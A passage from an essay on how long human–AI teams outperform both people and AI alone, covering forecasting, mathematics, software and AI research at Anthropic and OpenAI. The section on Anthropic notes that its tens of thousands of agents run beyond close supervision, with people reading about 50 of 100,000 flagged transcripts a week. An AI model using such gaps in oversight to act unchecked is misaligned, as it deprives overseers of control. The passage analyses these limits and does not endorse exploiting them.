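Even a person who is as accurate as the AI may have little to add. If two forecasters have equal errors with a correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the mean squared error by

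(1 + ρ) / 2

Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.96 between GPT-5's errors and people's. At that correlation, averaging their forecasts would reduce the error by only 2%. People and bots read much the same news, and events that surprise one usually surprise the other. If the errors of Pros and bots are as strongly correlated, a team of both will have only a tiny lead over either alone while the two are equally accurate, and that lead will disappear soon after the bots move ahead.

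### The people who build the bots

People still contribute to the bots' accuracy by designing them. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders who had won prizes in a recent forecasting contest. The builders worked on getting their bots to find the right information and reason coherently, and on finding out whether changes had helped. They often added complexity that did not help, partly because they tested their bots piecemeal.

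*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in the autumn 2025 contest, the five best custom-built bots beat the same model with a standard prompt by 5 to 11 points per question. The leading models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so good design added roughly as much as nine months of model progress. A builder who stopped work would lose that advantage to someone using a standard prompt with a model released nine months later.

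So far, bot design seems to be getting more valuable. Metaculus enters its own simple bots in every contest, and one came first in early 2025, but none reached the top ten in early 2026. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner of the Metaculus Cup, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

As in chess and protein structure prediction, people moved from giving answers to building the systems that give them. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a writer who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen thinks the open question is how much supervision the bots still need. Preseen's bot drew on election results it had read in Amharic for one forecast, and few people could have checked that work as quickly as the bot did it.

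### From helper to author in mathematics

In 2000, the mathematician Timothy Gowers predicted a golden age in which computers would do the more routine parts of research while people supplied the deeper ideas. He thought this golden age, in effect a cyborg period, was "unlikely to last for long". The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University declared in April 2026 that the golden age was beginning. They had just solved an open problem in Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, by combining AI-written code with an automatic logic solver and a proof checker. Six months later, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, most of which its AI had found from a single prompt.

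In 2025, AI was mainly a helper. That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, told Live Science in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures within the next few years, and that a few of the results might be high-profile.

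In the spring and summer of 2026, people and AI often built on each other's work. In May, OpenAI published an AI-generated counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem from 1946. Within a week, mathematicians had adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture. Abhishek Saha, a professor in London, did several weeks of routine research in one day with GPT-5.5 Pro, and compared himself to a conductor who no longer had to be the whole orchestra too.

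By August, AI was finding complete arguments on its own. According to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found ten new results, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and it then translated the proofs into a form that a computer could check. In September, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

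The largest release came on October 6. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its AI about 4,000 problems and published solutions to 372. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning with OpenAI's public models. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. At Anthropic, a Claude model working with no human input found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic logic problem that computer scientists had expected to take exponential time.

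djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 had been resolved in the six months to early December 2026, when the previous record for a whole year was four. The count measures how fast the problems fell. It doesn't show how much people contributed, because some of the recent solutions came from AI alone and others from people with a lot of help from it.

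A human–AI team solved the most famous of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, a 160-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and Claude had proved it. According to the account quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge proposed that they try to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided the work to the right analogy, and Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end.

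The estimated length of the cyborg period depends on which events mark its start and end. It lasted 15 months if it ran from the Olympiad results of July 2025 to the October 2026 release, or six months if it began with the Ramsey proof. If older software counts, the period had begun by 2000, when computers were already doing what Gowers called the "boring bits". The period had not ended by November 2026 if Alpöge's guidance was essential.

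### What mathematicians still did

People chose most of the problems and stated them clearly. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes how Thomas Bloom, who keeps a list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, had to work out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones. An AI given such a list starts with that work already done.

Mathematicians also supplied many of the methods, through papers they had written for other purposes. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes finding one of his favourite techniques, and two papers based on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. His work helped the AI without making him part of a team. Once a technique is published, its inventor no longer has an advantage over an AI that has read the paper. If Amin and colleagues' argument about overlapping evidence is right, the cyborg period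 in mathematics is likely to be short, because mathematicians publish most of what they know.

The amount of guidance varied. For most of its 4,000 problems, OpenAI used one prompt, which asked for a full solution even if the problem was open. thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* lists a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis among the few exceptions. Both this result and Alpöge's later proof took more than one prompt. Guidance may still have mattered on the hardest problems, or researchers may just have paid more attention to the problem they most wanted to solve.

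A person was more closely involved in a cryptography result in July 2026. Working with one researcher, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic spent $100,000 on the model's output for its cryptography research. In one prompt, the model was reminded that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". OpenAI's ten results, published days later, cost less than $2,000 each.

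The quoted prompt contains no cryptographic idea. It pushes the model to go beyond an easy result, as a supervisor would push a student. If the researcher's contribution was mostly of this kind, a better model or a standing instruction could replace it, and the October release suggests that this soon happened. But OpenAI and Anthropic were working on different problems with different models, so the fall in cost and guidance can't be attributed to better AI alone. OpenAI also did not disclose how much it spent on problems its model failed to solve.

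Checking proofs depends less on people than it used to. Software such as Lean can confirm each step, though someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Of the 372 solved problems in the October release, 127 came with code that such software can check. Experts have to check the other solutions by reading papers that often run to more than 100 pages, and OpenAI later withdrew three manuscripts from this group.

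Explaining the results is the largest task left. Alpöge's proof filled 17 million lines of Lean code, according to Oikonomikos Tachydromos' *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of a report in the Guardian. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that the proof soon shrank to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that leading mathematicians were beginning to understand it. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, told the Guardian that the ideas were hard to find in the AI proofs she had examined, because companies train models to find answers, not to help people understand them.

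Some results were much easier to learn from than others. In July, Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, after a weekend's work with AI. Mathematicians quickly understood it and saw that they had been approaching the problem in the wrong way. A major advance on Hadamard matrices (grids of 1s and −1s with special properties) followed a month later, but nothing in it showed how anyone might have thought of it.

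Whether explanation keeps mathematics in its cyborg period depends on what the work is for. Explanation adds nothing to the score if the aim is a correct proof, and if the aim is human understanding, there is no AI-alone result to compare with, as Ciancarini and Pareschi pointed out about learning. Aaronson (2026) takes a middle position in *The Mathocalypse*. He thinks mathematicians who understood the ideas behind all the October results could use them to do many new things, some of them practical. Their understanding would then contribute to later proofs, unless, as he adds, people are happy to leave the understanding and the applications to AI as well.

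### The missing comparison

In an experiment on human–AI teams in mathematics, a person's mistakes would do less harm than in medicine, where a doctor who wrongly overrides an AI gives the patient a worse diagnosis. If a mathematician makes a bad suggestion to an AI whose proofs a computer checks, the checker rejects any false proof that results, and the AI can try again without the suggestion. In the override condition, f is therefore close to zero, and a person can only waste time and money. Even a small c would be enough for the team to solve more problems than the AI alone.

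In OpenAI's release, the AI failed to solve about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, which left a lot of room for human–AI teams to do better. If mathematicians working with the same model could have solved just 1% of the unsolved problems, they would have added 36 results, several of which might have made someone's career a year earlier. People working without AI had already failed to solve those problems, but that doesn't show what they could do with it. The cases in which AI was faster don't show this either. Gowers told The Decoder that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved a problem at the first attempt after he had spent a considerable time on it, but that compares AI with a person working without it.

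A fair test would divide the unsolved problems at random. Mathematicians would work with the model on one half, and the model would work alone on the other, with extra computing that cost as much as the mathematicians' time. If the teams solved more, mathematics would still be in its cyborg period by the budget test as well as the synergy test. If the model alone solved more, the period would be over, at least for problems that people have already stated. Until someone runs such a test, a cyborg period of six or 15 months in mathematics remains an inference from announcement dates. Outsiders could not easily run the test in October 2026, because OpenAI had not released data on which problems its AI had failed to solve.

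## Is the cyborg period in software and AI research ending?

The cyborg period in software has probably not ended, and it may have started only in late 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that software was already in its "centaur phase" and that the phase "may be very brief". Marmorstein replied in a May 2026 essay that coding agents (AI systems that write, run and test code over many steps) had not yet entered such a phase.

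Who was right depends partly on when the centaur phase begins. Chess centaurs won their tournaments after a computer had beaten the world champion, so by analogy the phase in software would begin once AI alone could match the best programmers. Under the definition used here, it begins as soon as human–AI teams outperform both people and AI working alone, which can happen well before AI matches the best people.

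### Does AI make programmers faster?

The most careful measurements come from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. In early 2025, it ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took longer when AI was allowed. In August 2025, METR began a second study with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports the results of both studies.

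| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first result put this kind of work in the human period, at least for experts who knew their projects well and used early-2025 tools. The later results are in the opposite direction, but both intervals include zero.

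METR thinks the second study probably understates the benefit of AI, because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, a saving of 90%. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it could not tell by how much.

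Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, and thought it had helped when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Value rises less than speed because people use AI for things that are quick to make but not very important, such as an interactive dashboard for their data.

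Even the lower figures may be too high. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among other developers in its trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Together, the trials and the survey suggest that programmers with AI overtook programmers without it between mid-2025 and early 2026. If so, Marmorstein's claim was too strong by May, unless the phase begins only when AI matches the best people.

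### Contests between people and AI

In programming contests, AI reached the level of the best human competitors in 2025. At the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak won a ten-hour optimisation contest, and an OpenAI model came second. In September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest. The best university team solved 11, and a Google model solved 10.

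Neither contest had a category for people working with the same AI, so the results can't show whether a team would have beaten it.

The contests also covered a much narrower domain than METR's trial. A contest problem comes with a complete description and automatic scoring. In a mature project, the maintainers know much of what makes a change acceptable without having written it down. This difference helps explain how AI nearly won a world final in the same year that it slowed experienced developers.

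### When AI writes 90% of the code

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing (described in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

The share of code written by AI depends on how a company counts. Amodei had already put Anthropic's share at 90% in October 2025, as Mint's *90% of code at Anthropic now written by AI* reported, yet Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more than 80% of merged code for May 2026. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or disclose how much of Claude's code is used without human edits. Comparing companies is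 also difficult. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI*, lists 75% for Google and 20–30% for Microsoft, but notes that some firms count new code and others count shipped code or AI-assisted work.

Software could still be in its cyborg period even if AI wrote all the code. Suppose an agent writes every line of a program, but on the first day an engineer notices that it has misunderstood what the customer wants and corrects it in one sentence. The team has still done much better than the AI would have done alone.

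Amodei has drawn a similar distinction. In October 2025, he said that a company whose AI wrote 90% of its code would usually need just as many engineers, who could edit the code, write the hardest tenth or supervise a group of AI models. In February 2026, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that going from 90% to 100% would greatly increase productivity, but that even at 100% engineers would still have higher-level work to do.

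A short calculation shows how much the human part can limit the gain. Let s be the share of an engineer's original working time that went on things AI doesn't do. Let r be the time it takes to direct and review AI's work, as a fraction of the time it would take to do that work by hand. Then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)r)

Amodei said that engineers end up ten times more productive when AI writes 90% of the code. That follows if s is 0.1 and directing and reviewing the AI take no time. If directing and reviewing take a fifth as long as doing the work (r = 0.2), the engineer works only 3.6 times as fast. If r is greater than 1, the engineer works more slowly with AI, which may be what happened to the developers METR studied in early 2025.

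Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used similar reasoning to examine Anthropic's earlier figure of an eightfold rise in code per engineer. A reader of his post commented that if engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and still needed that work in the same proportion to code, even instant coding could only double their code output. By the same formula, s must be 12.5% or less for an eightfold rise and about 2% or less for a 45-fold rise.

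Few engineers are likely to have spent 98% of their time writing code in 2024, so either AI now does much of their other work too, or they produce a lot of code they would not previously have thought worth writing. Anthropic gives examples of the second kind, such as tools for exploring an idea and long-postponed repairs. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

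### Who reviews it all?

An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need 45 hours a day to review 45 times as much with the same care. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the volume of code. The company now uses Claude to automatically review every proposed change. Anthropic's test on past code found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

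People must already contribute far less to each line of code than they used to, but their contribution to the result may have fallen much less if they concentrate on the most important decisions.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the most complex tasks. This could be because Claude makes fewer mistakes, or because staff check its work less closely, just as Google's employees intervened less once they had stopped watching the road. Someone would have to check the work that nobody corrected to find out which.

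The filing allows a rough version of the spending comparison that Gavenčiak suggested. Valued at the prices Anthropic charges its customers, the company's own use of Claude first exceeded its staff costs, excluding share-based pay, in April 2026. The value of that use rose more than 250-fold between January and September. If growth was steady, it doubled about every month and was about 30 times as high in September as in April.

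On that estimate, most of the combined budget now goes to AI, although running Claude costs Anthropic less than it charges customers. Yet Infobae reports that Anthropic also grew from 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Despite its early access to some of the best models, the company evidently still thought people were worth paying for. Many of its employees work in sales and other departments, so total headcount does not measure how much engineers add.

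### What it means for AI to "lead" research

Anthropic also estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports 1% for March, so nearly all the rise came within five months.

The estimate uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no area at AL5.

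Anthropic's own models placed work on the scale by rating internal records such as Slack messages. This method could miss a decision that two researchers made over lunch, or give Claude undue credit because someone described a project loosely. Staff may also write differently about their work as they get used to delegating it. Such errors could shift the figure by several points, but would have to be very large to explain the whole rise from 1% to 26%.

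A more basic limitation is that the levels describe who does the work, while the stages of a cyborg period depend on who would do it best. If a supervisor adds nothing to a task at AL4, that task is already in its AI period and the company just hasn't removed the person yet. But the supervisor might catch one disastrous mistake a month. Anthropic would have to run the same kind of work without supervisors to find out.

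People already cannot closely supervise everything AI agents do. About 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August, almost six for every employee. One of the company's safety monitoring systems flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people look at about 50 of them.

### Agents alone and agents with a person

Nobody appears to have published a randomised comparison between agents working alone and the same agents under human direction on real software projects. The closest substitutes are records of how often people intervene.

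OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. Among successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, more than half involved at least one human intervention. But some of those tasks might have succeeded anyway, and some interventions may have slowed the agent down. Comparing success rates with and without interventions would not show whether the interventions helped, because people step in more often when a task is going badly.

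Anthropic's figures suggest that Claude's need for help is falling fast. On its most open-ended coding tasks, Claude clearly succeeded without corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, according to a Claude model that judged the outcomes. The share of sessions that fell short of this standard halved about every 3.7 months.

If those sessions behaved like the first illustration, in which a person corrects half of the AI's errors and spoils 2% of its right answers, the team would lose its lead after the failure rate halved about 2.6 more times, in roughly March 2027. The estimate is fragile because nobody has measured how many of Claude's right answers engineers spoil, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. In a study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that the estimated value of a typical task rose by about 25% in seven months. As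 agents improve, people may give them harder work, which would keep the failure rate up and leave more errors for a person to correct.

Agents can work alone for a long time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a run on its MirrorCode benchmark in which AI worked for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The best model solved 56% of the benchmark's tasks. An engineer who checked the work once a day might have raised that figure at little extra cost, but the benchmark did not test this.

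Anthropic tested whether Claude could improve on its researchers' decisions. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive direction. It gave several models the work up to that point, and each proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also given the session's outcome, compared each proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated the proposal better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026.

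Because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, Claude could score above 50% and still have worse judgement than people overall. In 36% of cases, the newer model failed to beat a choice already known to be poor. The test measures how well AI can correct people. To find out whether people still improve on Claude's work, Anthropic would also need to collect moments when Claude went wrong and see how often a researcher would have noticed.

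### Research tasks that AI already does better

AI has overtaken people on several research tasks where someone else sets the goal and the scoring method. Anthropic tests how much each new Claude model can speed up the code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

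A second Anthropic experiment gave agents the more open problem of how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Methods were scored by how much they closed the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

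In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026), AI agents worked on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods reduced these failures more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did. This is good evidence that AI can now solve problems of this kind better than experts can. It leaves open whether one of those experts, working with the agents, could have improved on the agents' best methods.

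Choosing which research to do has proved harder. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better AI safety proposal in each of 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

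It seems unlikely that models score badly on TASTE because their judgement is better than the experts'. People agree with the expert labels much more often than they would by chance, and nothing suggests that the models' own choices lead to better research. The lack of progress between August and November is more striking, because the models improved greatly at other things in those months.

Differences between the tasks may explain why the TASTE results also seem to conflict with Claude's progress at choosing next steps. When a model chooses the next step in a debugging session, it can use error messages and earlier results, and the consequences appear within hours. A model judging a research proposal has only the text, and the proposal's value may not be clear for a year. People may therefore still improve the choice of projects after they no longer improve the choice of experiments.

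OpenAI's records fit that division of labour. High-level planning makes up a tiny part of what its researchers' agents write, and people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. The amount of text is a weak measure, though, because an important decision may be only one sentence long.

### AI research as a whole

The broadest evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as a research assistant under human control. It also saw "some signs" that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

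ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarising another of METR's conclusions, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If human–AI teams progress almost twice as fast as people did with weaker tools, and AI alone can't replace them, AI research is in its cyborg period.

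Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but the pace of progress rose only 1.9-fold. This may be partly because staff overestimated their gains. METR (2026) had earlier criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Individual productivity may also have risen more than overall progress, because researchers who finish their own tasks faster still have to wait for computing time or for other people's decisions.

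Knowing which of these delays matters most would help show how much people still contribute. METR examined what might hold progress back, but thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. McCandlish explained that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster.

### What would count as the end

The cyborg period in software will be over when agents given a stated goal do as well alone as they do with an engineer directing them. A company could run the test proposed above for mathematics, using real projects instead of unsolved problems. Reviewers who did not know which projects had involved an engineer would compare the results after some months, to give hidden bugs and maintenance problems time to appear.

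In AI research, the test would have to begin with the choice of problem. If people choose every problem and agents then do equally well with or without human help, only the carrying out of research has entered its AI period. A fuller test could have a human–AI team compete against agents working alone, with both sides choosing their own problems and having equal budgets. The winner would be the side whose discoveries improved the next model more.

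Even AL5 ratings across Anthropic's whole index would not settle the question, because they would show only that the company had stopped using people.

These tests would be easier to run than METR's trials in one respect, because no programmer would have to work without AI. But if the share of sessions in which agents need help keeps halving every four months or so, a study that takes a year to run and publish would describe agents that needed help about eight times as often as those available when it came out.

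## Can the length of a cyborg period be predicted?

Nobody has a reliable way to predict how long a cyborg period will last. Its length depends on how much AI has to improve between the point where human–AI teams first do best and the point where people stop adding anything, and on how fast AI improves over that stretch. Researchers can often measure the speed, but the amount of improvement needed is harder to know in advance. Most proposed predictors are attempts to guess that amount from features of the work.

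### A slow climb can end in a fast crossing

The obvious evidence for how quickly AI might overtake people is the history of tasks where it already has. AI Impacts estimated how long computers took to get from beginner to superhuman level in chess, and Grace did the same for Go. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) covered a fast-moving war game, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) covered a contest in labelling photographs.

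| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 21 years |
| Image classification | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |

The figures are not strictly comparable. "Top level" in StarCraft means that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat one strong professional 5–0. Whether it played better than people in general depends on whether an AI is allowed to give commands faster than a human hand can. In image classification, the lower mark is the median score of five untrained people, 81% correct, and the upper mark is the score of one trained person, 94.9% correct. Machines had also done worse than the untrained people for more than 14 years before those three years began.

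How long teams stay ahead depends only on how fast programs improve near the top level of play. Beginners and champions are about 2,000 Elo points apart in chess, and most of that gap comes from practice. A program that plays like a keen amateur is little help to a professional, so it can improve for decades while the game stays in its human period. If a longer climb to the top meant a longer cyborg period, Go's should have been more than half as long as chess's, but Go had a very short one or none.

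Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate. AI Impacts' ratings imply that the best ones gained about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020. They therefore gained roughly 500 points between 2006, when they passed the best people, and 2017, when they drew level with the best centaurs. AlphaGo gained about 360 points in five months of 2017. If Go professionals could have helped a program over a similar 500-point range, AlphaGo would have crossed it in about seven months at that rate. Elo points in chess and Go don't measure the same thing, so this estimate suggests only that the period would have lasted months rather than years.

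Computer Go programs began improving faster partly because a company started spending money on them. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* notes that programs at one event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors in October 2015. DeepMind also had a better method. A forecaster extending the trend from the laptop years would have missed both the added hardware and the better method, and the same could happen in any domain that the large AI companies have so far ignored.

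AI surpassing people quickly doesn't guarantee a short cyborg period, either. Machines passed the trained person in image classification in 2015, but the 2022 study by Steyvers and colleagues found that people could still improve image-recognition systems that were about as accurate as the people were. The study's photographs were distorted, which made them harder to classify than those in the contest.

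### Five predictors and ten domains

The table lists five proposed predictors alongside what happened. Most entries are rough judgements, and the dates of several periods in the last column are uncertain.

| Domain | AI's speed near the top | Cheap to check? | Can AI generate its own training data? | Do people have information AI lacks? | Legal or physical limits | Cyborg period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
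| Chess | Steady | Yes | Yes | No | None | 2 to 23 years, depending on the dates used |
| Go | Very fast | Yes | Yes | No | None | Very short or skipped |
| Structure of single proteins | Very fast | No | Mostly no | Little | None | Long with older software, short after 2020 |
| Hurricane tracks | Sudden jump in 2025 | Yes, within days | No | Little | Officials need steady forecasts | Unknown length, over by 2025 on average error |
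| Forecasting world events | Fast | Yes, after a wait | No | Little | None | Probably ending in 2026 |
| Mathematics | Very fast | Yes, for formal proofs | Yes | Little | None | 6 or 15 months, or still continuing |
| Software | Fast | Partly | Partly | Yes, unwritten requirements | Few | Began in 2025 or early 2026, still continuing |
| Diagnosis from written cases | Fast | No | No | No | Licences and liability | AI alone scored highest in three trials |
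| Fracture detection | Gradual | No | No | Sometimes | Licences and liability | Possibly continuing |
| Driving | Slow | Only over many miles | Partly | Little | Permits, building the cars | Perhaps over 10 years |

Chess and Go have the same entries in four of the five predictor columns. In both, the rules decide who won, a program can practise against itself, everything relevant is on the board, and no law requires a human player. Those four features therefore can't explain why teams lasted longer in chess. Speed can, but it is of little use for forecasting because it is visible only once the crossing has started.

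When results are easy to check, AI can improve faster, which probably shortens the cyborg period, but people can also stay useful to a stronger AI, which probably lengthens it. ImageNet gave researchers a huge set of labelled photographs and a public score to beat, and The Straits Times' *How can we tell good AI from bad?* draws the lesson "If you can measure it, you can automate it." A clear score also helps the human partner. Freestyle chess players got one after every game, while a doctor who overrides an AI may never learn that the decision was wrong.

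For training an AI, the number of answers already known may matter more than the cost of getting another. Protein shapes are expensive to measure, but DeepMind had many known ones to train AlphaFold on. It would have had far fewer for RNA, where experts still led in 2024. Comparing proteins with RNA is fairer than most comparisons in the table, because it involves the same contest and many of the same research groups.

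AI's ability to generate its own data seems helpful but not necessary. Weather models and AlphaFold learned mainly from records that people had collected. In chess, programs could have generated their own data for decades before one used this ability to reach the top, so a forecaster would also need to know whether anyone had found a method that works.

Information that only people have is the predictor with the best theoretical support, which comes from the model by Amin and colleagues. It fits software, where maintainers know things they have never written down, and diagnosis from written cases, where doctors and AI read the same text and AI did best. But work that depends on private information is usually also hard to check, so these cases can't show whether the private information or the difficulty of checking explains the result. AI can also gain access to private information. For example,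 an engineer who starts recording her meetings gives the coding agent much of what only she knew.

Laws and physical limits mostly delay adoption. They lengthen the performance stage only where they keep AI from getting the data or equipment it needs to do the work well.

### Does it matter whether people can explain their skill?

*Nothing to Check*, a 2026 essay by a venture capital investor, proposes "legibility" as the single predictor of how long a cyborg period lasts. It argues that the period is long when people can explain what they contribute and check the machine's work, and short when their skill is intuition, because a machine that acquires the same skill leaves them nothing to add. The investor puts chess and driving in the first group, and Go and protein structure prediction in the second. Venture capital would also have a short period, since two good partners who disagree about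 a founder can't settle it by exchanging reasons.

The investor's claim has some merit, because a person has to recognise an AI's error to correct it, and reasons help. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists caught more of GPT-4's mistakes when they saw its reasoning than when they saw only a list of diagnoses. But that experiment tested the effect of seeing the AI's reasons, while the investor's claim is mainly about whether people can give reasons for their own answers.

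Mathematics is the clearest counterexample. Mathematicians have to write out every step of a proof, so their reasons are as explicit as any skill's, yet AI went from helping with proofs to writing them itself in 15 months or less. Proofs can also be checked, but that gave people no special role, because software can check formal proofs. The bird experiment is a counterexample in the other direction. People recognise a bird at a glance and would struggle to say how, but they still improved on the AI.

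The investor's four cases are also weaker evidence than they look. The essay gives chess a 20-year period, but human–AI teams already had only a small lead in 2007. People contributed usefully to protein structure prediction for many years before 2020, including Foldit players who worked by eye. Human drivers can see the road, but Google's employees stopped watching it while the car drove itself.

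Being able to explain a skill can even shorten the cyborg period, because developers can then build it into the machine. AlphaFold's researchers soon trained it to work without their trick of cutting up long proteins, and a program now corrects weather models' biases as hurricane forecasters do. This effect has probably grown, because a language model can read an expert's explanation directly, whereas a programmer once had to translate it into code.

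A reader of the essay suggested predicting the length instead from whether the AI can easily produce verifiable answers to learn from. This is possible in Go but not in venture capital, where an investment can take many years to pay off. On this view, venture capital should have a long cyborg period, whereas the investor expects a short one, so venture capital would be a useful test of both ideas.

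The best evidence so far is the Kickstarter experiment, in which even the best investor couldn't improve on Gemini's ranking. This fits the essay's prediction, but the investors had no private information and no chance to judge the founders in person. A better test would let investors interview the founders first, then measure whether their ranking improved on the AI's. It could also give the AI a transcript of the interviews, to find out how much of any benefit came from meeting the founders in person.

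### The slowest task in the chain

Many people expect long cyborg periods because most jobs are chains of tasks. Economists use "weak link" models for work in which the worst step limits the whole. In the simplest version, output is

Y = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

where xᵢ is how much the worker or machine at step i can handle. If an insurance office can read 100 claims a day, price 100 and inspect 20 damaged houses, it settles 20 claims. An AI that reads and prices 10,000 a day leaves the total at 20. The office still needs its inspectors, and the job as a whole stays in its cyborg period until a machine can inspect houses as well.

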